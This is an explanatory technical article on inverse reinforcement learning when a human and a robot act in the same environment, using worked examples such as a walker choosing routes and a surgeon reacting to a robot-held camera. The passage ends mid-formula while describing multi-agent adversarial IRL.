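# Inverse Reinforcement Learning When Human and Robot Act in the Same Environment

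## Reward inference with one agent and games with two

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. An IRL program is given the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Engineers use IRL when a goal is easier to show than to write down. For example, a good driver can demonstrate a lane change in seconds but would struggle to say how many metres of clearance are worth one second of delay.

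The standard methods assume that the person acts alone while a program watches. But many robots work alongside the people they learn from. When a robot holds the camera during an operation, the surgeon's movements depend partly on where the robot points it. Inferring what the surgeon wants then requires some game theory, the mathematics of agents whose results depend on each other's choices. Both the single-agent methods and the games build on the Markov decision process.

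### Walking home as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent making a series of choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list its usual components: a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities T(s'|s, a) for the next state s', a reward function r(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

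A person walking home from a station can cross a muddy field in five minutes or follow a paved path in ten. The walker loses one point for every five minutes of walking and a further θ points for crossing the mud, where θ depends on how much this walker minds mud. The states are the station, the field, the two halves of the path, and home. In this example, every move succeeds. If a gate into the field jammed one evening in ten, the walker would get into the field with probability 0.9 and stay at the station with probability 0.1.

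A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, V^π(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards for someone who starts in s and follows π. The quantity that matters most for IRL is Q∗(s, a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s') + γ max_a' Q∗(s', a') ]

Every walk ends, so we can set γ = 1. Crossing the field is then worth −1 − θ, and taking the path is worth −2. A walker with θ = 0 should cross the field, and one with θ = 2 should take the path.

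### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem: extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They also characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Jordan Alexander reproduces the condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Write a₁ for the action that the policy picks in each state, P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, P_a for the same matrix under another action a, and r for the list of state rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

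(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state under the observed policy. So the condition requires the next state's value to be, on average, at least as high under a₁ as under a.

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, passes this test whatever the person did, because all states then have the same value. Any solution multiplied by a positive number is also a solution. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used heuristics to deal with it. Among the rewards that pass, they favour one that clearly separates the observed action from the next best, and they penalise large rewards so that most states end up with a reward of zero. Both preferences are sensible, but the walker's behaviour gives no evidence that the walker's actual reward has these properties.

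Shaping produces a less obvious family of solutions. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at home, and change the reward to

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state). The total reward of every route from the station therefore changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best. Let Φ be 5 in the field and 0 elsewhere. The new reward adds five points for stepping into the mud and subtracts five for stepping out, so a walker who hates mud still takes the path. Someone who saw only the five points for stepping in would conclude that the walker loves mud. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from positive scaling, shaping is the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when one knows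 nothing more about the MDP.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand, such as which route to take. The shaped reward meets that standard, but the zero reward does not, because a robot that settled on it would have no reason to prefer either route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a program built to imitate a person doesn't need the person's true motives, but one built to find out what the person prefers does. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a unique reward by adding a least-squares rule, which may not select the walker's actual reward.

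### Bayesian inference, with numbers

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on a single answer and computed a probability for each candidate reward. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are likelier but mistakes occur:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(η Q∗(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a' exp(η Q∗(s, a'; θ))

The parameter η measures how strongly an action's value affects the human's choice. At η = 0 the human picks at random, and as η grows the human almost always picks the best action.

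The observer starts with a prior P(θ) over the candidates and solves the MDP once for each of them, which yields Q∗. The formula then gives the probability of each observed action. Multiplying these probabilities together and weighting them by the prior gives the posterior:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, θ)

Suppose θ is either 0 or 2, with equal prior probability, and η = 1. One evening the walker takes the path. If θ = 2, the field was worth −3 and the path −2, so the path had probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.73. If θ = 0, the field was worth −1, and the path had probability 0.27. The posterior probability of θ = 2 is therefore 0.73, and a second evening on the path raises it to 0.88. With η = 3, a single evening would have given 0.95, and with η = 0.1, only 0.52. The posterior depends heavily on η, which the observer usually has to assume.

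Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into one overall constant, although it changes with the reward. In this example the path is worth −2 under both hypotheses, so with a constant denominator the observer would learn nothing from seeing the walker take it. The version above follows Skalse and colleagues' definition, which normalises over the actions available in each state.

A program can act on the posterior by planning for the average reward under it. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss of value, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. Before the first evening, the average mud penalty is 1 and the two routes tie. After one evening, it is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, so the total penalty is 2.46 for the field and 2 for the path, and the program chooses the path.

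With many states, nobody can list every candidate reward, so Ramachandran and Amir sample rewards. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards and updates the optimal policy only when a step makes another action better. They tested it on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated demonstrators that acted well but imperfectly. It came closer to the true reward and lost less value than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Because the demonstrators were simulated, these results are good evidence about the computation but little evidence about people. The likelihood is still in use; *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) adopts it directly and extends it to several experts with different rewards.

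Under the noisy model, a zero reward no longer explains all behavior, because a person with nothing to gain would choose at random, and that is hard to believe after a month of evenings on the path. The ambiguity from reward shaping remains, because shaping lowers Q∗ by the same Φ(s) for every action in a state and so leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Multiplying the probabilities also requires the human's policy to be stationary, meaning that it does not change in response to earlier actions and observations. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption, and they also assume that the human is already trying to collect reward and is not exploring.

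### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. A route ζ has probability proportional to exp(θ·f_ζ), where f_ζ counts the route's features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and θ weights them. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the human's average feature counts, so it builds in no preference between routes beyond what those counts require.

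The two models can assign different probabilities to routes with equal rewards. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives the separate route one half and the others a quarter each. On GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the most likely route under maximum entropy shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, a modest improvement on the action-by-action model's 77.3%.

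The route formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, handles chance correctly by letting each choice depend only on what the person could know at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the maximum-entropy approach.

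### A robot on the same path

If a delivery robot is added to the paved path, the next state depends on both the human's action a^H and the robot's action a^R, so the transition probabilities become T(s'|s, a^H, a^R). An MDP extended in this way is a Markov game. The human follows a policy π^H and the robot follows a policy π^R. Each has a reward function, and the two functions may coincide, conflict or partly overlap.

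In a single encounter, the human and the robot each choose either the dry lane or the wet lane of the path. If they choose the same lane, they block each other and both score 0. If they choose different lanes, the one in the dry lane scores 3 and the other scores 1.

If the robot's policy π^R is fixed and depends only on the current state, the human faces an ordinary MDP, called the induced environment. Its transition probabilities are Σ π^R(a^R|s) T(s'|s, a^H, a^R), summed over the robot's actions. The human's **best response** to π^R is the policy that earns the human the most reward in this MDP. For example, if the robot takes the dry lane 90% of the time, the wet lane is worth 0.9 to the human and the dry lane 0.3, so the best response is to take the wet lane.

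A pair of policies is a **Nash equilibrium** when each is a best response to the other. The path example has three equilibria: the human takes the dry lane and the robot the wet one, the reverse, or each takes the dry lane with probability 3/4. The payoffs alone do not determine which one will occur.

In a **quantal response equilibrium**, both players are Boltzmann-rational, and each responds to the other's actual, noisy behaviour. With η = 1, each takes the dry lane about 62% of the time, and they block each other in slightly more than half of their encounters. As η grows, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

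In a **Stackelberg game**, one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. If the robot commits first to always taking the dry lane, the human is left with the wet lane and a score of 1. If the human commits first, the scores swap. Committing first therefore gains a player two points, although the rewards and the path are the same in both cases.

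### Planning with a belief

So far both players know the whole state. A robot that does not know θ faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. The agent keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and after taking action a and receiving observation o it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

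b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) Σ_s T(s'|s, a) b(s)

where O gives the probability of each observation. The agent then plans over beliefs as an MDP agent plans over states. The posterior of 0.73 from the first evening is a belief of this kind, about a hidden θ that never changes.

Planning over beliefs lets a robot calculate the value of information. Suppose a robot guide has to lead the walker home and considers θ = 0 and θ = 2 equally likely. Either route has an expected value of −2. If the robot asks first and gets a truthful answer, it can pick the field in one case and the path in the other, for an average of −1.5. Asking is worthwhile if it takes less than two and a half minutes, which equals half a point in this example.

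### From 1998 to 2016

Stuart Russell proposed the problem in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the observer has a model of the environment and measurements of what an agent does and senses, and must determine the reward the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods followed within the decade.

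Work on reward inference with several agents began around 2010. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues considered four traffic signals at neighbouring junctions, each with its own priorities, under a central controller that balances them. Their program observes the signals, infers a reward for each, and then learns to control them jointly. They point out that learning each signal's reward separately can go wrong because what is best for one junction may be bad for the next. A year later, Waugh and colleagues inferred payoffs from how people played games in which the players need not cooperate.

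In all of this work, the learner observes the human but does not act alongside them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the learner a player in a two-player Markov game, which later authors call an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ. The human therefore has a reason to teach, and may give up some reward on one action so that the robot learns more from it.

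## Why the method fails when the human responds to the robot

A robot working beside a person changes how much reward the person's choices bring. Single-agent IRL has no term for this effect, so it attributes the effect to the person's preferences.

Suppose the walker who chooses between the muddy field and the paved path does not mind mud, so θ = 0, but a security robot locks the gate to the field four evenings in five. The walker cannot see the gate from the station. Anyone who finds it locked has lost five minutes and must still take the path, for a total of −3. The field is then worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.6, and the path is worth −2. With η = 1, the walker takes the path 65% of the time. A program that assumes the gate always opens would need a mud penalty of 1.6 to account for the same 65%. It would wrongly conclude that the walker dislikes mud, when the walker avoids the field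 because the gate is often locked.

### The induced environment

In the induced environment, the transition probabilities are averages over the robot's actions. Call them T̄(s'|s, a^H). When the reward also depends on what the robot does, the human has to average it in the same way:

r̄(s, a^H) = Σ π^R(a^R|s) r(s, a^H, a^R)

A human who cannot see the robot's current choice has to plan with these averages, so the value of an action becomes

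Q∗(s, a^H; π^R) = r̄(s, a^H) + γ Σ_s' T̄(s'|s, a^H) max_b Q∗(s', b; π^R),

where b ranges over the human's next actions. The formula for a Boltzmann-rational human stays the same, except that π^R now appears inside the value from which the observer infers the reward.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, assume that rewards depend only on the state, so the robot affects the human only through T̄. They describe the robot as a designer of environments. In their main example, the human walks through a maze towards a target, and the robot, which does not know where the target is, decides which doors to unlock. Each robot policy gives the human a different maze. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study single-round games, which have no later states, so the robot affects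 the human only through r̄.

Single-agent IRL is still valid inside one induced environment. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward explains a policy applies unchanged if the observer uses the averaged transitions. The observer can often estimate those transitions without modelling the robot, by counting how often each state follows each human action in recordings made while the robot was running. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) extends IRL to observers who know neither the dynamics nor the strategy of the demonstrator's opponent, and suggests chess as an application because large libraries of expert games exist.

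Using the right averages removes the error in the walker example. An observer who knows that the gate opens one evening in five values the field at −2.6 − 0.2θ, and correctly infers θ = 0 from the walker taking the path 65% of the time. But the evidence is much weaker because the gate is usually locked. A walker with θ = 2 would take the path 73% of the time, only slightly more than the walker who doesn't mind mud. If the gate were always open, the walker with θ = 2 would still take the path 73% of the time, but the one who doesn't mind mud would take it only 27% of the time.

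The maze experiment shows the same dependence on the robot. Kleine Büning and colleagues had a simulated human walk to a reward in the top right corner of three different mazes, and ran Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method on each walk separately. Although the reward never changed, the method produced three different maps of where it probably was. This is a single illustration, and the simulated human followed the assumed model, but it shows that the method can go wrong even when the human does not behave erratically.

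### A camera that moves half the time

When the reward depends on the robot's action, even knowing the averages exactly is not enough. The surgical example below is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A robot holds the camera during an operation. At each moment it either keeps the camera steady or moves it to follow the surgeon's instrument, each half the time. The surgeon knows these frequencies from experience but cannot tell what the robot will do next. She can cut or wait. The reward for cutting is 2 if the camera stays steady and −2 if it follows her instrument, because the moving picture makes the cut less accurate. The reward for waiting is 0.

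The average payoff of cutting is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, the same as waiting. With η = 1, she cuts half the time. A single-agent program given only her choices would wrongly infer that she is indifferent between cutting and waiting, when she actually has a strong preference that depends on the camera.

The program's conclusion would change if the robot's habits changed, although the surgeon's payoffs stayed the same:

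| Share of time the camera is steady | Average payoff of cutting | How often she cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 12% |
| 25% | −1 | 27% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 1 | 73% |
| 100% | 2 | 88% |

The program would infer from the first row that the surgeon dislikes cutting, and from the last row that the surgeon is keen to cut.

Suppose the observer knows about the camera and tries to infer the payoffs for cutting under a steady camera and under a moving one. The only relevant information in the recordings is the 50% cutting rate, which determines only the average of the two payoffs. A second surgeon, who likes the instrument to stay in the centre of the picture, might get −2 from cutting under a steady camera and 2 under a moving one. She would also cut half the time, as would a surgeon who gets 0 in both cases. Every cut and every wait has probability 0.5 under both of the first two hypotheses,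 so an observer who initially considers the first two surgeons equally likely will still do so after a thousand operations.

The difference matters when the robot acts on the result. Suppose the robot shares the first surgeon's payoff and can commit to one camera policy, which she will learn and respond to. If it always holds steady, she cuts 88% of the time and they earn 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average. If it always follows, she cuts 12% of the time and they earn 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24. A robot that has inferred the reversed table expects to earn 1.76 by following, so it follows, and they earn 2 points less per decision than if it had held steady. Leaving the camera on its old mix would have been slightly better than following, since that earns 0.

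An uneven split between steady and following lets the observer tell the first surgeon from the reversed one, but it doesn't separate every pair of surgeons. If the camera is steady 60% of the time, the first surgeon's average payoff from cutting is 0.4 and the reversed surgeon's is −0.4, so their cutting rates differ. But another surgeon, who gets 0 from cutting under a steady camera and 1 under a moving one, also has an average of 0.4. The robot should follow the instrument for her and hold steady for the first surgeon. One average cannot determine two payoffs, whatever the mix. Bergerault and colleagues prove more generally that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed pair of policies can guarantee a good decision.

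Some uses of IRL avoid this problem. If the camera keeps its old mix and the hospital only wants to predict how long operations will take, the prediction requires only the average payoff, and all three surgeons who cut half the time are interchangeable. The ambiguity is then harmless by Skalse and colleagues' standard. It does harm when the hospital wants to decide how the camera should move, which is the usual reason for inferring the surgeon's reward.

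### Conditioning on the robot's action

An obvious fix is to add the robot's action to the state. The program then measures how often the surgeon cuts when the camera is steady and how often when it is following, rather than how often she cuts overall.

This works if she sees what the camera is doing before she chooses. She then cuts 88% of the time under a steady camera and 12% under a moving one. Her overall rate is still 50%, but the observer can work out both payoffs from the two rates. With the payoff of waiting fixed at 0 and η = 1, the payoff of cutting is the log of the odds that she cuts: ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 for the steady camera and −2 for the moving one. If the observer began with even odds between the original and the reversed table, a single cut under a steady camera would raise the probability of the original to 0.88.

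If she chooses before she can see the camera's action, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. She cuts 50% of the time whichever action the camera takes, so a program that assumes she saw the action will infer a payoff of 0 in both cases. Ignoring the camera at least left the true table among the candidates, but conditioning on an action she could not see rules it out, and more data increases the probability the program assigns to a wrong table.

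The method can also fail when the robot reacts within the interval that the recording treats as one step. Suppose the camera follows the instrument 80% of the time when she cuts and 20% of the time when she waits. Cutting is then worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2 to her, and she cuts 23% of the time. In the recording, she cuts in 55% of the steps where the camera follows and in only 7% of those where it holds steady. A program that conditions on the camera would infer payoffs of about 0.2 for cutting under a moving camera and −2.6 under a steady one. Because it treats the camera's reaction as the cause of her choice, it recommends the policy she likes least.

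An engineer can solve these two problems by recording when the image reached the surgeon's screen and when her hand moved, then conditioning only on what she had seen before her hand moved. But she may also be anticipating what the robot will do next, which timestamps can't show.

Consider a second invented example. The robot holds a piece of tissue under traction, which means that it pulls the tissue taut so that the surgeon can separate it cleanly. She is deciding whether to start a delicate step that takes a minute. The step pays 3 if the robot keeps up the traction and −3 if it lets go. Not starting pays 0. At the moment she decides, the robot is holding the tissue, and she can see that it is. She thinks it will keep holding with probability q, so starting is worth

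3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3.

With η = 1, the step is worth 0 to the surgeon at q = 0.5, and she starts it 50% of the time. At q = 0.9 it is worth 2.4, and she starts it about 92% of the time. The tissue, the robot's present action and her payoffs are the same in both cases. A program that conditions on the robot's present action would still assign the step a reward of 0 in a hospital where q = 0.5 and 2.4 in one where q = 0.9, which might make surgeons in the second hospital appear bolder.

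The equation for the value of an action shows why. Suppose the human sees a^R before acting. Then

Q∗(s, a^R, a^H) = r(s, a^H, a^R) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s, a^H, a^R) Σ_c π^R(c|s') max_b Q∗(s', c, b),

where c is the robot's next action. Conditioning has removed the average over the robot's present action, but π^R is still there, in the average over its next one. It drops out only if nothing after the present step depends on the robot, or if the human ignores the future altogether. The first camera example met this condition because each cut was over in one step. Most joint work lasts longer. A person who hands a robot one end of a table has to consider whether it will still be holding that end in a minute's time.

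People respond to recommender systems in a similar way. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said he knows people who avoid clicking on an item because the system would then show them more like it. Suppose a video is worth 1 to a viewer, and the week of similar videos that follows is worth −3. Clicking is then worth −2 in total, and with η = 1 the viewer clicks only 12% of the time. A program that assumes clicks depend only on the value of the video itself would infer that the viewer dislikes it. Hadfield-Menell was describing acquaintances, so his remark doesn't establish how common the habit is, but it shows that people without any technical role in a system sometimes take its policy into account when they act.

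These viewers are protecting their own future recommendations. A person may also act differently to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule out such teaching with an assumption they call "demonstration by expert", under which the human performs the task as well as possible, as if no robot were learning from it. The inference can fail even when this assumption holds, as it does for the surgeon with the moving camera, who does her job with the camera she has and has no interest in what the robot learns.

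### What deployment changes

Developers usually record people, infer a reward, train a robot on it and then deploy the robot. Deployment replaces the robot policy used during the recording, which changes the induced environment and the behaviour of anyone who responds to the robot.

Recordings of surgeons working with a human assistant have the same problem. Suppose the assistant keeps the camera steady 90% of the time. Cutting is then worth 1.6 on average, and the first surgeon cuts 83% of the time. If a robot takes over the camera and keeps it steady only half the time, she cuts 50% of the time. The recordings accurately showed how she responded to the assistant, which differs from how she responds to the robot.

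Even a robot that has inferred the right reward can go wrong if it assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the recordings. In the traction example, suppose that the old robot usually let go, so that q = 0.1. Starting the step was worth −2.4 to the surgeon, and she started it 8% of the time. Suppose also that the developers now know her payoffs exactly, and know that keeping up the traction reduces the reward by 1 point whether or not she starts, because the arm could be doing something else.

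If the designers assume that the surgeon will go on starting the step 8% of the time, holding the tissue earns 0.08 × 3 − 1 ≈ −0.75 and letting go earns 0.08 × (−3) ≈ −0.25, so they program the robot to let go. But if the surgeon knew that the robot would always hold, she would start the step 95% of the time, and holding would earn 0.95 × 3 − 1 ≈ 1.86. With a robot that always lets go, she starts it 5% of the time, and letting go earns 0.05 × (−3) ≈ −0.14.

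New recordings would not reveal the mistake, because the surgeon would hardly ever start the step, as the developers expected. She avoids it because the robot lets go, and her avoidance in turn causes the robot to let go.

Bergerault and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring a policy. Regret, a common measure, compares the policy with the best alternative while holding the other player's behaviour fixed, so it suits an opponent who will not adapt. They prefer a measure that compares policies after the other player has responded to each one. Their example is a wildlife agency that has watched how poachers respond to one pattern of ranger patrols and wants to choose a better one. The poachers will respond to the new patrols too, so the agency should not assume they will keep to their old routes.

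How much the old data misleads depends on how quickly people notice that the robot has changed. Suppose the surgeon estimates q by counting, starting as if she had already seen the robot hold once and let go once. Her first estimate is 0.5. After eight holds in a row, it is 0.9, and her rate of starting the step has risen from 50% to 92%. To a program observing her during those days, she would appear to like the step more and more. Her policy changes as she learns about the robot, which violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that it is stationary. Early on, she might also start the step a few times just to find out whether the robot can be trusted, and the program would count those attempts as signs of preference too.

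People who have worked with one machine for years may adapt slowly or not at all. Their old behaviour then still predicts their actions well for a while, but it is weak evidence of what would suit them best. The calculations here assume that the surgeon knows the robot's policy and responds to it with the same η each time. This assumption makes the mechanism clear, but it means the calculations cannot show how fast real surgeons would adapt.

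It is also unclear how many rounds of adjustment a model should include. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this question on the show when he and Hadfield-Menell discussed inverse reward design, a method in which a designer writes a reward function for one environment and the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wants in others. Filan pointed out that once the robot does this, the designer's best response would probably no longer be the original reward function. Hadfield-Menell agreed that a designer who thought harder about deployment might write something different, but said that the model was meant for cases in which people do not think that far ahead. His answer is reasonable for a designer who writes one reward function and moves on, but less convincing for a surgeon who works with the same robot every day and has many chances to adjust.

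Deployment can affect groups of people as well as individuals. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell described users who post enraging material on YouTube because they have found that it gets more responses. An observer who inferred these users' tastes from their posts would overestimate how much they enjoy outrage. He added that recommender systems did not explicitly model their effect on what people will want in future. Changing what people want goes beyond the surgical examples, in which behaviour changes but θ stays the same. If θ changes too, the reward inferred from old data may be out of date even if it was once correct.

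### What a learning algorithm has to represent

An algorithm that learns from people who respond to a robot needs more than a list of states and human actions. It has to represent:

- **The reward for each pair of actions,** r(s, a^H, a^R; θ). A reward that depends on a^H alone cannot express that cutting is good under a steady camera and bad under a moving one.
- **The robot's policy at the time of each observation.** Its actions alone are not enough, since the surgeon who expects the robot to hold and the one who doubts it may both be looking at a robot that is holding.
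- **What the human had seen before acting,** including any part of the robot's action that was already visible.
- **What the human believed about the robot's policy.** After a software update, the surgeon responds to the robot she remembers until she has seen enough of the new one.
- **How the human's policy would change with the robot's.** Without this, the algorithm can describe past operations but cannot compare two camera policies that the surgeon has never worked with.

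The last item can also help the robot discover its mistakes. Suppose it believes the reversed payoff table and switches to always following the instrument. If it models the surgeon's response, it expects her to cut 88% of the time, but she waits 88% of the time. Starting from even odds between the two tables, two waits in a row would raise the probability of the correct table to 98%. A single-agent program would infer from the same waits that she doesn't like cutting.

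Kleine Büning and colleagues build several of these items into a Bayesian method. They divide the interaction into episodes. In episode i the robot commits to a policy π^R_i, the human responds, and the observer multiplies the probabilities of the human's actions under that particular policy:

P(data | θ, η) = Π_i Π_t π^H(a^H_{i,t} | s_{i,t}, π^R_i; θ, η)

Here t counts the steps within an episode. The method also infers η, so the observer doesn't have to guess in advance how reliably the human picks the better action. The old data remains useful when the robot changes its policy, because the formula treats each human action as a response to the policy the robot was using at the time.

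The method does not model the human's beliefs. It assumes that the human observes the robot's whole policy at the start of every episode and that both sides know the transition probabilities. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the harder case, in which the human sees only the robot's actions, as a natural extension. The surgeon is in that position because she has to learn by experience whether the robot will keep hold of the tissue. An algorithm that assumed she knew q from the first day would wrongly attribute her caution to a dislike of the step.

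## Learning by watching several agents who respond to each other

In the maze experiments, the program that inferred the reward also controlled the robot. A program that has only recordings of two surgeons at work, or of a team on a production line, cannot control any of the people. It has to infer what each person wants, although they were responding to each other.

Single-agent IRL assumes that the observed behaviour is close to optimal. With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so most methods assume instead that the observed policies form an equilibrium, in which each agent responds well to the others' policies. The program can estimate these policies from the same recordings. The inferred reward depends on which kind of equilibrium the program assumes.

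### One recording, four rewards

Suppose two people often meet on the path with a dry lane and a wet lane. Each takes the dry lane 62.4% of the time, independently of the other. The observer knows that blocking each other is worth 0 and having the wet lane to oneself is worth 1, but doesn't know d, the value of having the dry lane to oneself.

In a Nash equilibrium, people who use both lanes must find them equally good on average. Someone in the dry lane has it to themselves 37.6% of the time, and someone in the wet lane 62.4% of the time, so 0.376d = 0.624 and d is about 1.7. In a quantal response equilibrium, the dry lane can be better than the wet one, because people sometimes choose the worse lane by mistake. The choices then satisfy

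ln(0.624/0.376) = η(0.376d − 0.624),

and the answer depends on η.

| Assumption about the two people | Inferred value of the dry lane |
|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium, η = 1 | 3.0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, η = 3 | 2.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.7 |
| A controller directs both to maximise their total reward | −1 |

The last row is absurd, but it follows from the assumption. The two people block each other in 53% of their encounters, and a controller maximizing the total would accept that only if taking different lanes also added up to 0, which requires d = −1. The other three rows fit the lane choices equally well, so more recordings of the same kind would not help the observer choose between them.

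Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*, inferred rewards for the players of a simulated ball game under different assumptions about how the players interact. They then gave each agent a cautious policy based on its inferred reward and had the agents play each other for 5,000 simulated rounds per match. In one match, the first agent's reward was inferred by assuming an adversarial equilibrium, in which no player loses when the others change their play. Its opponent's reward was inferred from the simpler assumption that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The first agent won 32% of rounds and lost 36%. In some matches neither agent could score, so a more elaborate equilibrium assumption did not guarantee a useful reward.

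### From a central controller to adversarial imitation

Natarajan and colleagues did not need to choose an equilibrium, because the central controller of their traffic signals maximises a weighted sum of the signals' rewards. The joint policy is then optimal in the ordinary sense, so Ng and Russell's approach still applies, with one reward per signal. The weights can be larger for signals beside a motorway. Their method finds the rewards by linear or quadratic programming and scores policies by average reward per step, because discounting can favour short-sighted policies.

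In a five-by-five grid where the agents were heading for the centre, the inferred values correctly peaked at the centre and fell towards the edges. The traffic results are harder to judge. In the states that Natarajan and colleagues list, the expert always chose one action, while the learned policy chose that action only 30% to 43% of the time. They say the other actions can be better than the expert's, but they report no traffic delays to confirm this.

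*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) removed the controller and used regret, the amount a player could have gained by switching from one action to another. On the path with d = 3, a person who replaced every choice of the wet lane with the dry lane would gain 0.19 points per encounter. Since the observer does not know the payoffs, the method looks for predictions that have no more regret than the observed behaviour under all the payoffs it considers. Among these, it picks the one with the highest entropy, and the calculation also produces a reward function. The players can make mistakes, because the method compares predictions with the players' own regret.

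Estimating regret takes a manageable amount of data. A bound in the 2013 version of *Computational Rationalization* implies that about 380 observations are enough to estimate the regret of 100 possible switches to within a tenth of its range, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 possible switches, about 610 observations are enough.

These early methods relied on tables of states or on optimisation programs that become too slow in large problems. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced them with neural networks. For each demonstrator, their method, MAGAIL, trains an imitating policy and a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. Each policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that its discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. A developer who knows that the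 agents share a reward, or that their rewards are opposed, can build this into the discriminators.

Song and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are in a Nash equilibrium and that the reward allows only one. The second assumption fails in the path example, which has three equilibria. Their theory also compares each copy with its demonstrator while the other demonstrators behave as before. This comparison can't be made from recordings, because nobody can put a copy among the original demonstrators afterward, so the practical algorithm runs all the copies together.

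"Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares its method, MAGAIL, with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state. In a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, MAGAIL matched the expert after 200 demonstrations, while cloning still fell well short after 400. In another task, simulated walkers carried a long plank over bumps that were absent from the ten demonstrations. Walkers trained with MAGAIL failed 26.2% of the time, and those trained by cloning failed 39.8% of the time. Some of that advantage probably comes from practice, since MAGAIL trains in the environment with the bumps and cloning uses only the recordings.

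### The adversarial loop in full

When MAGAIL works perfectly, its discriminators cannot distinguish copies from demonstrators, so they output 0.5 for everything and contain no information about the reward. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which changes the discriminator so that a reward can still be recovered from it.

Yu and colleagues also used a different equilibrium, in which the agents revise their choices in turn, each responding Boltzmann-rationally to the others' current actions. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. On the path with d = 3 and η = 1, two such people would block each other 17% of the time, compared with 53% in the quantal response equilibrium, because each can react to the lane the other has actually chosen. This distribution usually has no simple formula, so they maximise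 the probability of each agent's action given the others' actions, and prove that with enough data this gives the same answer as fitting the joint distribution directly.

Let i stand for either agent, H or R, and write q^i for the copy of agent i's policy. The discriminator has the form

D^i(s, a^i, s') = exp(f^i) / (exp(f^i) + q^i(a^i|s)),

f^i(s, a^i, s') = g^i(s, a^i) + γΦ^i(s') − Φ^i(s).

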